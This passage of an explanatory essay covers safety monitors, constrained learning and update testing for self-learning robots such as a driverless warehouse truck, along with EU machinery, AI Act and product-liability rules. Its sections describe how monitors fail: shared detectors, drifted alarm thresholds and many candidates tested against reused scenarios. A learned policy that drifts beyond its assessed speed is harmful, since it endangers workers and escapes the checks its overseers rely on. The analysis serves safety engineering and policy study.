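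| Learning method | Two-legged robot: speeding cost | Reward | Four-legged robot: speeding cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 7,368 | 2,079 | 9,181 | 3,282 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 496 | 1,536 | 886 | 2,709 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 1,631 | 312 | 2,690 |

Both methods reduced speeding by at least 90%, but they also cut reward by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the robots earned reward for running fast. Neither method eliminated speeding, and the two-legged robot's measured speeding under Safe EWC varied so much between runs and tasks that the standard deviation was larger than the average.

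The result also depended on how the penalty was applied. Safe EWC subtracts a penalty from the reward after each violation. When the researchers instead added the same penalty to the error that the training algorithm minimises, the two-legged robot's speeding cost rose from 393 to 6,423, almost as high as with no constraint. They suspect that the other terms in the calculation outweighed the penalty. A manufacturer that made this mistake could still accurately say that its truck was trained with a safety penalty.

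Other researchers have built barrier functions into training. Nguyen and colleagues report that a G1 trained this way learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate filter during use. But if a later update weakens the learned behaviour, such a robot has no filter to catch its mistakes.

### Updates with a way back

A manufacturer can also keep the policy frozen while the machine works and change it only in planned steps. The trucks send their records to the manufacturer, which trains a new version offline, tests it and releases it if it passes. Gao and colleagues separate release from activation, so a truck could receive the new version during the day and activate it only once parked and empty.

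Nguyen and colleagues order the tests by the resources they need. The first limits how much one update may change, so that people can detect and reverse a bad one. The next runs the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world. Two more check for any loss of protected safety skills and any conflict with what the owner wants. People can pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts against change throughout. The scheme is a proposal that combines separate lines of research.

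They would also limit the size of each update according to how well the robot can predict its results. After a technician fits a new gripper, for example, the robot's model of the world still describes the old one, so the robot would be allowed only small changes to its grasp until it has gathered more experience. But the robot uses the same model to test updates in simulation, so if the model is wrong about the robot's own body, an unsafe update may pass every trial.

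Testing many candidates raises the chance that a bad one gets through. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time. If the maker submits 20 unsafe policies in turn, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Reusing the same test scenarios makes this worse, because engineers who see the results will adjust the next candidate to suit those scenarios. Zhou and colleagues recommend fresh evidence or a statistical correction. Some published methods can also return no policy when the evidence is too weak, which is useful because the system would otherwise always pick the best candidate, even when all of them are bad.

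The risks also add up over a machine's life. If the maker releases a version every month for ten years and wants the total chance of a serious violation to stay below 1%, a simple way to guarantee this is to keep each version's chance below 1% ÷ 120, or about one in 12,000. With fewer releases, the limit for each version could be higher.

Going back to an earlier version is a limited safeguard. The old policy may not suit the warehouse's new layout, and restoring it cannot repair a worn brake. If a fault takes a month to appear and the maker updates the truck nightly, the maker may have to go back about 30 versions.

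### A monitor whose sensors also learn

Suppose the truck's maker replaces the scanner with a camera and a learned person detector, and retrains the detector along with the policy. Say the policy drives at a person on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one person in 1,000. If these errors are independent, they coincide about once in a million approaches. But if the policy and the monitor use the same detector, and it has learned to overlook crouching people, both will fail on the same approaches. The combined rate could then be close to one in 1,000, and the monitor would add almost no protection.

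The same problem can affect a boundary on a map. The truck that redraws its map every night might be confined to an area whose corners the maker entered as coordinates. If the new map is rotated by one degree, a point on the boundary 50 m from the centre of rotation moves by 87 cm, which could put a walkway inside the permitted area. The truck's software would still place it within the limits.

Engineers can allow for a sensor error if they know its maximum size. Zhou and colleagues cite a self-balancing Segway that used a camera and a barrier function with an added margin for measurement errors. If a detector is accurate to within 10 cm, the maker can add 10 cm to every stopping distance. Retraining may change that accuracy, so the added distance is reliable only if the maker freezes the detector or measures its error again after every update. A conventional scanner or a barrier fixed to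 the floor avoids this problem.

### Safe steps that add up to harm

A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several actions. For example, the packing arm might be allowed to lift boxes of up to 25 kg onto a shelf that holds 150 kg. It learns to save time by putting every box on the nearest shelf. Each 20 kg box is within the arm's limit, but the eighth brings the load on the shelf to 160 kg, and the shelf may collapse on anyone standing below.

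Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, survey this problem in robots that handle objects over many steps. A robot can appear competent at each step while an early mistake, such as misunderstanding which object to move, stays hidden until a later contact. They found weak formal support for safety in long tasks that involve contact, and few tests that measure safety in such tasks.

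The maker can guard against an overloaded shelf by having the monitor keep a running total of the weight on it. Existing monitors can enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as never opening a clamp before something supports the part. But someone has to write each rule, so the maker must already have thought of the shelf being overloaded. Limits on single actions are easier to set without knowing what the machine will learn, because they can come from the physical limits of its motors, while rules about sequences have no comparable source.

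### Averages that allow single violations

The ceiling in constrained learning applies to an average, so a machine can stay within it and still hurt someone. If the maker allows an expected 0.01 violations per trip, a truck that makes 100 trips a day can average one violation a day and stay within the ceiling. Coursey and colleagues chose such a soft limit to study the balance between safety and adaptation. They acknowledge that a hard limit would require the machine never to forget a safe response.

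The cost function may also treat minor and serious violations alike. In the running-robot experiments, each moment above the speed limit counted the same, whether the robot was slightly over the limit or going twice as fast. A truck trained on a similar cost could lower its score by replacing many slight excesses with a few very fast runs. Designers can make the cost rise with the severity of the violation, or constrain the worst outcomes instead of the average, but neither method blocks a particular action on the warehouse floor. Constrained learning can reduce how often the truck needs its brakes, but it cannot replace them.

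### An update that upsets the monitor

Some monitors are themselves statistical. One design uses the numbers inside a robot's model to calculate a score for how likely the robot is to fail. To calibrate it, engineers might record 99 successful runs and set the alarm just above the 95th-lowest score. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, it has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm.

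An update changes what the model's internal values represent, which can shift the scores that trigger the alarm. If all the scores fall, the alarm may not sound during a real failure. If they rise, it will sound constantly, and a supervisor may raise the threshold to quiet it, which Zhou and colleagues warn can conceal a decline in safety. Even before the update, the calibration only limited false alarms and did not guarantee that the alarm would detect failures.

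The maker would have to record new runs on real trucks for every version, which takes time. Zhou and colleagues recommend assessing the policy, the monitor and the backup controller together, because under a new policy the truck may also reach the handover at a speed or angle from which the old backup cannot recover. A nightly schedule leaves little time to record the runs and assess all three parts.

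### Whether to freeze the model

Many of these difficulties disappear if the manufacturer freezes the model permanently. The monitor stays calibrated to the model, test results remain valid for the same conditions, and all failure-free hours count as evidence about the same policy. In their 2024 report, ISO and the IEC give the main argument for freezing, which is that a continually improving model moves away from the behaviour engineers rigorously tested, and this undermines the evidence that it is safe. The model may also come to favour common situations over rare but critical ones, as a truck does when it learns that an aisle is usually empty.

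In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue the opposite, that many systems trained by reinforcement learning should never stop learning. They identify four kinds of change after a system goes into use. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when workers start to avoid the truck. The surroundings change for other reasons, including wear. People change the system's goals, and situations arise that the training never covered. A frozen policy therefore gets steadily worse until someone retrains it.

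They demonstrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint grows stiffer as it rusts. The frozen policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to perform well. They answer the safety objection to continued learning by arguing that fixed policies "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and that both bring risks of their own.

The pendulum convincingly shows that a frozen policy can fail, and the physical KUKA arm, whose frozen policy ran into its joint limits, supports this. But the need for maintenance is not in itself an argument for learning, because people keep most machinery safe by intervening. A technician can oil a joint or replace a brake pad, and a truck can be designed not to start once its stopping distance exceeds the limit.

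Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that still receive a reliable reward signal. This condition is much easier to meet for productivity than for safety. A truck gets reliable feedback about delivery times on every trip, but it may get none about danger until it hits someone. Their two successes in commercial use are Cursor's code suggestions, where acceptance rose by 28%, and Lyft's matching of drivers with passengers, which brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. A poor suggestion or match does little harm, so these results don't show how much harm a learning truck might do before it improved.

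Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning when the system triggers it itself, so the two approaches can overlap. They also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. They still object that people usually decide when to retrain, but for a machine that can injure someone, that decision is a useful point for a check.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that after each update, a frozen truck's monthly chance of an accident rises by *a* every month as conditions change, and each update carries its own chance *b* of causing an accident. If the maker updates every *n* months, the average extra risk per month is about

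*an*/2 + *b*/*n*

which is lowest when *n* = √(2*b*/*a*). If an update is eight times as risky as a month's drift, the best interval is four months. Nightly updates would then carry about 60 times as much extra risk, and waiting two years about three times as much. A cheaper and better test would reduce *b* and justify more frequent updates. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a learning truck, so neither side can show that its preferred interval is the safer one.

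### What standards and aviation guidance cover

Existing standards give manufacturers little help with that choice. ISO and the IEC acknowledged in 2024 that mature standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on safety functions working correctly, did not deal with AI, and that some forbade it. Their report sets no binding rules. It discusses switching away from an AI system and supervising it within safe limits, but it does not cover AI used to make a design inherently safe. If a truck's low speed is a design measure and a learned policy controls that speed, the manufacturer needs guidance from another source.

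ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed specification, *Artificial intelligence*, whose planned guidance again includes using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. Voting on a committee draft of the worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Nguyen and colleagues point out that current standards assume a machine's certified behaviour stays fixed. They suggest turning robot safety standards into rules so that a computer could check each proposed update against them. The closest existing tool they cite, ShieldAgent, checks the actions of software agents against written policies and misses about 10% of violations.

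The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts by sorting AI into three levels according to how much authority people give it: assistance to a person, cooperation with a person, and advanced automation, in which the person may be elsewhere or absent. Its first regulatory proposal, in November 2025, covered the first two levels and supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In its latest draft guidance, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and the third level, and invited comments until 12 August.

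These levels do not separate frozen models from those that keep learning. An autopilot trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen could have far more authority than an assistant that adapts to its pilot every day, yet the assistant's original tests would go out of date sooner. In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA recognises that systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in where and how people use them, and calls for assurance throughout a system's life. EASA has not said in these announcements whether an aircraft system may keep learning in flight.

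## When a learned change calls for a new assessment

A machine that learns to do something its first risk assessment didn't cover may need a new assessment. Reassessing it after every nightly update would be unworkable, so the law needs a threshold. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets the threshold at a "substantial modification", and whoever carries one out takes on the manufacturer's duties.

### The definition, condition by condition

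The European Union set four conditions in Article 3 of the Regulation, and a change has to meet all of them:

1. It is a modification of the machine, by physical or digital means, after sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It makes certain new protection necessary. Either the machine needs extra guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or it needs extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

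A learned change can probably meet the first condition. The word "digital" covers software, and Annex III refers to modifications "generated by the machinery", so a change the machine makes to itself can count as a modification under the Regulation.

Suppose the driverless truck learns to drive at 1.8 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s, which its maker had not planned for. It then needs 2.16 m to stop, but its scanner's field is only 1.3 m long. That meets the second and third conditions. The fourth depends on the remedy. If the truck needs a second scanner that can also trigger the brakes, somebody has to add a protective device and alter the safety control system, so the modification is substantial. But if a technician can lengthen the existing field by changing a setting, nobody adds a device, and on a literal reading the modification is not substantial, even though the danger was the same.

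The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023, text as signed) is looser. It describes a modification as substantial when the change requires "new significant protective measures", and doubling the length of the field could well be significant. A court can use a preamble to interpret a definition but not to override it. The preamble also excludes repairs and maintenance that leave the machine compliant.

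The higher speed could meet the fourth condition in another way, through stability. A truck that turns at speed *v* on a bend of radius *r* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. On a bend of 1.5 m, that is 0.96 m/s² at the old speed and 2.16 m/s² at the new one. If the wheels are 0.6 m apart and a tall load raises the centre of gravity to 1.5 m, the truck starts to tip at about

9.81 × 0.3/1.5 ≈ 1.96 m/s²

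The machine is stable at 1.2 m/s but falls over at 1.8 m/s. Keeping the new speed may require ballast or a wider set of wheels, in which case the modification is substantial.

Suppose the truck learns the route past the packing benches, and someone examines it and decides that a warning sign is enough. The route is unplanned and increases the risk, but the modification is not substantial, because a sign is neither a guard nor a protective device and does not improve stability. Even a fence in front of the benches might not make the modification substantial, because adding one does not require changing the truck's safety control system.

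Finally, suppose the maker planned from the start for the truck to learn speeds of up to 2 m/s and fitted a 3 m field. The truck's new speed of 1.8 m/s then does not meet the second condition.

| Learned change | Planned? | Protection it needs | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s, with too short a field | No | A second scanner connected to the brakes | Yes |
| 1.8 m/s, with too short a field | No | A new setting on the old scanner | Probably not |
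| 1.8 m/s, with loads that could tip the truck | No | Ballast or wider wheels | Yes |
| A route past the benches | No | A warning sign | No |
| 1.8 m/s, within a planned limit of 2 m/s | Yes | None beyond the 3 m field already fitted | No |

Whether a change calls for a new assessment depends on the kind of protection it needs, not on how many people it could hurt. This makes some sense for a rebuilt press, where a serious change usually involves new guards and wiring. It suits learned behaviour less well, because a truck can become much more dangerous without anyone touching its hardware. The definition also gives people a reason to choose a weak remedy, since putting up a sign avoids the new assessment that a second scanner would require.

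The manufacturer has to assess the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. If it tried to avoid the second condition by foreseeing everything, for example by writing in the manual that the truck may learn any route and any speed, it would also have to assess the foreseeable hazards of those routes and speeds. If it assessed only one speed, the truck would not have complied when it was sold.

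There is little practical guidance. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch industry brochure, contains a flowchart for sorting changes into repairs, substantial modifications and other categories, with a separate step for digital modifications. The Commission's guide has a working group on substantial modification, according to IBF Solutions, but none of the four chapters endorsed in November 2026 covers that topic.

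### A modification that no person carried out

Under Article 18, the "natural or legal person" who carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer. That person must assess the machine's conformity, draw up the documents and declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. In an assembly of machines, the duty covers only the machines whose safety the change affects. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

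When a truck modifies itself, someone has to determine who, if anyone, carried out the modification, because the law does not treat the truck as a person.

The answer is easy if the maker retrains the policy on its own server and sends it out, or if the owner installs another company's learning software, because someone has clearly modified the machine. An update that the maker plans only after the sale seems able to count as substantial, since the preamble refers to updates the maker foresees when it sells the machine.

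It is much harder to say who modified the truck if it learns on board. The maker wrote the reward and the learning procedure, and the owner supplied the empty aisle, but neither chose the speed of 1.8 m/s. The owner sees the truck every day and can switch it off, which is some reason to treat the owner as the modifier. But an owner who uses the truck as the instructions describe has only used it. A small warehouse also could not write technical documentation for a policy that even specialists find hard to interpret.

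The manufacturer knows far more, but it can hardly be said to "carry out" a change that happens in someone else's building two years after the sale.

There may be no need to settle this or to identify a modifier, because the Regulation already requires the maker to prevent modifications that the machine generates and that could lead to a hazardous situation. If the truck learned a dangerous speed, its control system probably failed that requirement when it was sold. As soon as the maker has reason to believe the system failed, it must correct, withdraw or recall the truck under Article 10. If the truck endangers people, the maker must also tell the national authorities immediately.

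This argument is good for changes the manufacturer could have prevented. It is weaker for changes nobody could have foreseen, because under Annex III a manufacturer need only come as close as possible to objectives that the state of the art does not allow it to meet. A truck could therefore become dangerous through a change that the first assessment did not cover, that no person made, and that does not show the original design was unlawful. It is unclear under the Regulation who must then reassess the truck, which is a separate question from who pays for an injury.

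### Changes approved in advance

Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by having the maker describe the permitted changes before sale. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider (the Act's word for the maker) determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation, including how the system will stay in compliance as it changes. The Act's definition of a substantial modification is also stricter on one point than the Machinery Regulation's. It excludes only changes foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, so a change the maker foresaw but left out of that assessment is not excluded.

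The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed version called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the plans a basis in statute in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA recommends three parts:

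- a description of the modifications, specific enough for a reviewer to judge each one;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release the update;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination.

Such a plan might allow the truck to learn speeds of up to 1.3 m/s on its existing routes. The protocol could require records from at least 5,000 trips, a braking test with the heaviest load and the most worn brakes allowed, a month's trial on three trucks, and a stored copy of the old policy. In the impact assessment, the maker would have to consider what happens when a higher speed coincides with another permitted change, such as a heavier load.

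The three systems differ most in who examines the plan:

| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker settles before sale | Foreseeable hazards from intended evolution | Predetermined changes and how the system stays compliant | Modifications, protocol and impact assessment |
| Who examines it | Usually the maker alone | The maker or a notified body, depending on the product | The FDA |
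| Effect | A planned change is not a substantial modification | The same | No new application for changes made under the plan |

For a truck outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, the maker both writes and approves the plan. The maker can still follow the FDA's three parts, but if it writes a vague plan instead, nobody may notice until something goes wrong.

Even an approved plan has a weakness. In Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, the concern is that small permitted changes may add up to a substantial one, and that it is unclear how a change control plan would prevent this. The truck shows how quickly it can happen. Suppose a plan lets each update raise the top speed by no more than 5%. The speeds and stopping distances are then:

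| Version | Top speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 1.20 m/s | 1.08 m |
| First update | 1.26 m/s | 1.17 m |
| Second update | 1.32 m/s | 1.27 m |
| Third update | 1.39 m/s | 1.38 m |

The third update makes the stopping distance longer than the 1.3 m field, although no single update changed it by more than the plan allowed. The remedy is to compare every version with the machine as assessed rather than with the previous version.

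Crabtree and colleagues based their study on about five hours of conversation with five people, including a former policy expert at the UK's medical device regulator and three staff of a device manufacturer. That is enough to identify a problem but not to show how common it is. The conversations also suggest why a manufacturer might stretch a plan. The manufacturer's research director said that a change the regulator considers substantial can require a new clinical trial and application, which can take up to a year and a half.

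### Noticing that the machine has changed

These rules help only if somebody notices the change. That person must first know which parts of the machine can learn, which is not always obvious. A cybersecurity expert told Crabtree and colleagues about a car braking system with roughly 20 sensors, all of which used machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the system believed the vehicle contained no machine learning.

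Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires a machine to be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration. If a learned policy counts as software, each night's retraining should leave an entry in that record. The entry would show that the truck changed on Tuesday night, but not that it now cuts across corners. An authority could ask for the source code, but the European Union defines source code as something written in a programming language and understandable to humans, which a file of weights is not. The Regulation also lets authorities ask for the "programming logic", but a manufacturer could reasonably dispute whether weights count as that either.

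Behaviour logs are more informative, provided someone compares them with the behaviour that was assessed. A record of the truck's top speed would have shown the change from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s on the first day, and a map of its routes would have shown that it had been to the packing benches. Both checks are easy because the risk assessment already contains the limits.

Rare events are much harder to monitor. Suppose the scanner normally has to stop a truck for a person twice in 1,000 trips, and the truck makes 500 trips a week, so the owner expects one such stop a week. If the software raises an alarm at five or more stops in a week, it will give a false alarm about once in five years, which most owners would tolerate. But if the truck becomes twice as likely to need stopping, the chance of an alarm in any week is only about 5%, so the owner would wait 19 weeks on average to find out. If all 100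 of a maker's trucks changed this way, the maker would see about 200 stops in a week instead of 100 and know at once. If only one changed, it would add about one stop a week to the total, which the maker would not notice.

Workers' reports of near misses can fill some of this gap, because people notice things that logs don't record, such as having to jump out of the way. A form that asks where the truck was, what it did and whether it had done so before would help an engineer match the report to a version. A fall in the number of reports does not necessarily mean the truck has become safer, since workers may be keeping out of its way or may no longer expect anyone to act on their reports.

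The threshold at which these observations lead to a stop should also come from the risk assessment. The truck's stopping distance reaches 1.3 m at about 1.34 m/s. The maker could have the software suspend learning and send a report at 1.25 m/s, then stop the truck at 1.3 m/s, when it still needs only 1.24 m to stop. The lower threshold gives someone time to investigate the change before the truck is stopped.

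Two of the people Crabtree and colleagues interviewed described what can go wrong with such thresholds. The cybersecurity expert pointed out that stopping when the brakes might be faulty sounds sensible for one car, but is a problem if 40 million cars do it within the same hour. A fleet of warehouse trucks that received the same update could also halt together, some of them across fire exits. The research director's company built software that could answer "I don't know" and pass a medical image to a person. It did so for about one image in ten, and some customers complained about the extra work. The owner of a truck that keeps stopping to report on itself may also want the threshold raised.

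For now, the law requires little monitoring of this kind. Manufacturers need to test samples of the machines they have sold, and investigate the results, only when they consider it appropriate to the risk. They need to keep a register of complaints only "if necessary". For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires a monitoring plan, reports of serious incidents, and logs that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. A law passed in July 2026 will determine whether those duties apply to machinery.

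### Machinery leaves the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation begins to apply on 20 January 2027. Dealers can still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old Directive before that date. The AI Act's high-risk rules were also originally going to apply directly to some machinery, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

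The change was a late addition. The Commission's proposal did not include any changes to the Machinery Regulation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), which the British government wrote because the Regulation applies in Northern Ireland.

The lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap, because a manufacturer of a machine-learned person detector might have had to satisfy two sets of rules about the same device. The preamble to the Omnibus cites the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules. It is not quite consistent about the overlap, since a few paragraphs earlier it describes the AI Act as complementing the rules for individual products "without duplicating them" and lists ways the Act already limits the burden.

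The Commission will set the equivalent requirements for machinery in a delegated act, a law it makes under powers from Parliament and the member states. These requirements, due to apply by 2 August 2028, must reflect the AI Act's core rules for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. For systems that continue to learn, one of the core rules requires makers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output shapes the data it later learns from.

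Article 43, which contains the rule on predetermined changes, is not on the list. The related documentation requirement is among the core rules, so a machinery maker might have to describe its predetermined changes without the AI Act's assurance that they will not count as substantial. The Machinery Regulation's own exclusion of planned changes would provide much of the same assurance, but its wording is looser.

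### The unions' objection

Trade unions opposed the move, and Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's position in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages, and the driver and safety representative have no record from which to find out why. They argue that the Omnibus replaced binding rules with a promise, that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry over the safeguards.

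Their complaint about the wait until 2028 is weaker than it looks, because moving machinery out of the AI Act did not cause the delay. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems in other products, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. Machinery makers would have had until the same day if machinery had stayed in the Act.

The Machinery Regulation's rules on movement space and on recording safety decisions apply specifically to self-evolving machines, so Ståhl and Romani also overstate their case when they write that the regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The records solve only part of the problem in the forklift example, because they are for national authorities, not safety representatives, and a detector that stopped learning in the factory may not count as "self-evolving".

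The objection is much stronger for the period after August 2028. The AI Act's rules would have taken effect automatically on that date, whereas machinery will have no such rules if the Commission's delegated act is late. Parliament and the member states have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this to four, so the Commission would have to finish by about the beginning of April 2028 to be safe. Manufacturers would want the text long before that.

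Some protection may also be lost. The AI Act requires employers that use a high-risk system to monitor it, tell the provider about risks and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. That duty would have been valuable for learned changes, which employers are often the first to see, but it is not on the list of rules to transfer. General workplace safety law still requires employers to protect their staff. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also expects that the Commission may leave out AI Act requirements where the Machinery Regulation already deals with a risk. That could sensibly remove duplication or reduce protection, depending on how closely the two rules match. EUROGIP concluded that the aim was to reorganise the duties, not drop them, and that the effect would depend on the delegated act.

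No draft of that act appears to have been published by early December 2026. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had "launched a proposal", but they went on to describe only its mandate to write one.

### What applies in the meantime

From January 2027 until the delegated act applies, a maker of learning machinery has to follow the Machinery Regulation as it stands, including the outside check for safety functions listed in Part A of Annex I. The Omnibus also lets makers rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. A high-risk system that meets those standards is presumed to satisfy Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption will be of limited use at first because Annex III will have no requirements under that heading until the Commission adds them, and the AI Act's standards are late.

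The unions also consider standards a poor substitute for law, because standards can explain how to meet a requirement but cannot create one. How standards are written has drawn criticism too. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission on 27 November about the bodies that write them.

The dispute may affect few machines at first. AI in machinery counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or a product in its own right, and the product belongs to an Annex I category that can require outside assessment. After talking to manufacturers, the British government expected relatively few machines to qualify at present.

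The learning truck would probably not be among them. The Omnibus narrowed safety functions to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks, and its preamble excludes those that serve only "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". A policy that learns quicker routes fits that description well. An ordinary warehouse truck is also not in Annex I, so the result would be the same even if the driving policy arguably counted as a component whose failure endangers people, as it plainly can. The truck's maker can go on assessing it alone after August 2028, under the general rules on foreseeable evolution and substantial modification.

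## Who answers for harm caused by learned behaviour

Suppose a maker sells the driverless truck in March 2027 with its paperwork in order, and the owner never alters it. By 2029 the truck has learned a quicker route past the packing benches and drives it at 1.8 m/s instead of 1.2. On 1 June 2029 a packer steps back from her bench, 1.2 m in front of the truck. The scanner detects her at once, but the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the truck by 1 m/s every second. It is still moving at about 1.4 m/s when it hits her and breaks her leg. At 1.2 m/s, the speed the maker assessed, it would have stopped 12 cm short of her.

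In the EU, the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if the maker was not careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, contains the current rules and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, so neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered a product first sold on that day. The legislators corrected this in May 2026.

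The packer can claim for her injury, medical bills and lost earnings, but compensation for pain depends on national law. If an insurer has already paid her, it may be able to bring the claim in her place. The warehouse cannot use the Directive to claim for crushed stock, because only natural persons have rights under it.

### Whether the truck is defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The packer cannot prove a defect merely by showing that the truck learned.

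According to the preamble to the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Article 7 still requires a defect, and a preamble cannot override an article. The manufacturer is therefore not liable for every injury from unexpected behaviour, even though the preamble, read literally, implies that.

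The packer has a good case that the truck was defective. The test is what the public at large may expect, and people can reasonably expect a truck that brakes for pedestrians to be able to stop from any speed it selects. A warning in the manual that the truck may learn new speeds would not protect the maker, because according to the preamble a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. It is also no defence that the truck was lawful when sold, unless obeying a legal requirement made it defective.

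### A defect that arose after the sale

The maker's most natural defence is that the truck was safe when it left the factory. Under Article 11, a maker is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale or arose later.

The packer can reply that the defect was there from the start. The truck learned to drive at 1.8 m/s after the sale, but the maker had sold it with a reward for quick deliveries, a scanner field of fixed length and nothing to prevent it from driving too fast to stop within that field. This seems the better description, because a different design would have prevented the accident whatever the truck learned. If the court accepts this argument, the defence fails.

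If the court instead decides that the defect arose in 2029, the outcome depends on who controlled the software. The maker cannot use the defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control, or from the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied. A maker that can send updates counts as having control, even if it never sends one. The defence therefore fails if the maker retrains the policy on its own server, and probably also if the truck learns on board but can receive updates.

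Liability is harder to settle for a truck that learns on board and has no connection. Its maker could argue that control ended at delivery, because the maker can no longer supply updates and did not make the change itself. But the preamble lists "machine-learning algorithms" among the software for which manufacturers should remain liable, and it treats software they supplied as within their control. A maker might be tempted to leave out the connection to support its argument, but it would then lose its easiest way to correct a dangerous truck.

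### A defect that nobody could have discovered

The maker also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the maker's own engineers knew.

Which date matters is less clear. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" while the product was within the maker's control. One paragraph of the preamble repeats both, while another mentions only the period of control. If the period of control applies, the maker of a connected truck must take into account everything people could have discovered by June 2029, including from the truck's own speed records.

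The defence looks weak for this truck on either date. Simple arithmetic on the reward is enough to show that the truck may learn to drive faster, and Nguyen and colleagues stated in 2026 that changes to a robot after delivery can introduce physical hazards. The defence would be stronger if the truck had sped up because of interference from a type of scanner that did not exist when the truck was sold. Even then, the defence would weaken for later accidents once somebody had worked out the cause.

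Countries can also abolish this defence, within limits. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. A packer in Finland could therefore win a case that she would lose in Germany.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. In August 2026, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing their laws, and five countries had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the 9 December deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).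 If the packer's country was late, she may face a dispute about which rules apply to a truck sold in March 2027.

### Leaving the hazard out of the analysis

Even if the maker never considered that the truck could learn to drive at 1.8 m/s, that is no defence, because the packer does not have to prove carelessness. The omission may well hurt the maker's case, because the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess foreseeable hazards from a machine's intended evolution. If the packer shows that the maker broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the truck was defective.

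An omission can also expose the maker to claims for longer. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the sale, in this case in March 2037. But under the preamble, a product that continuous learning has substantially modified counts as newly supplied on the day of the change. If the truck's new speed in January 2029 is a substantial modification, the ten years may run until January 2039. A change that the maker planned could not restart the period in this way. By the same reasoning, a truck sold in 2025 might come under the new Directive if learning substantially modified it in 2028, although no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

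A maker gains little by not looking for hazards, though a cynical one might still prefer not to. If it writes down that the truck may outrun its scanner and then does nothing, the packer can ask to see the document, and the maker can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the defect. But if it never looks, an expert can still testify that anyone competent would have found the hazard. A maker that found it could also have fitted a longer scanner field and prevented the injury.

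### What the packer has to prove

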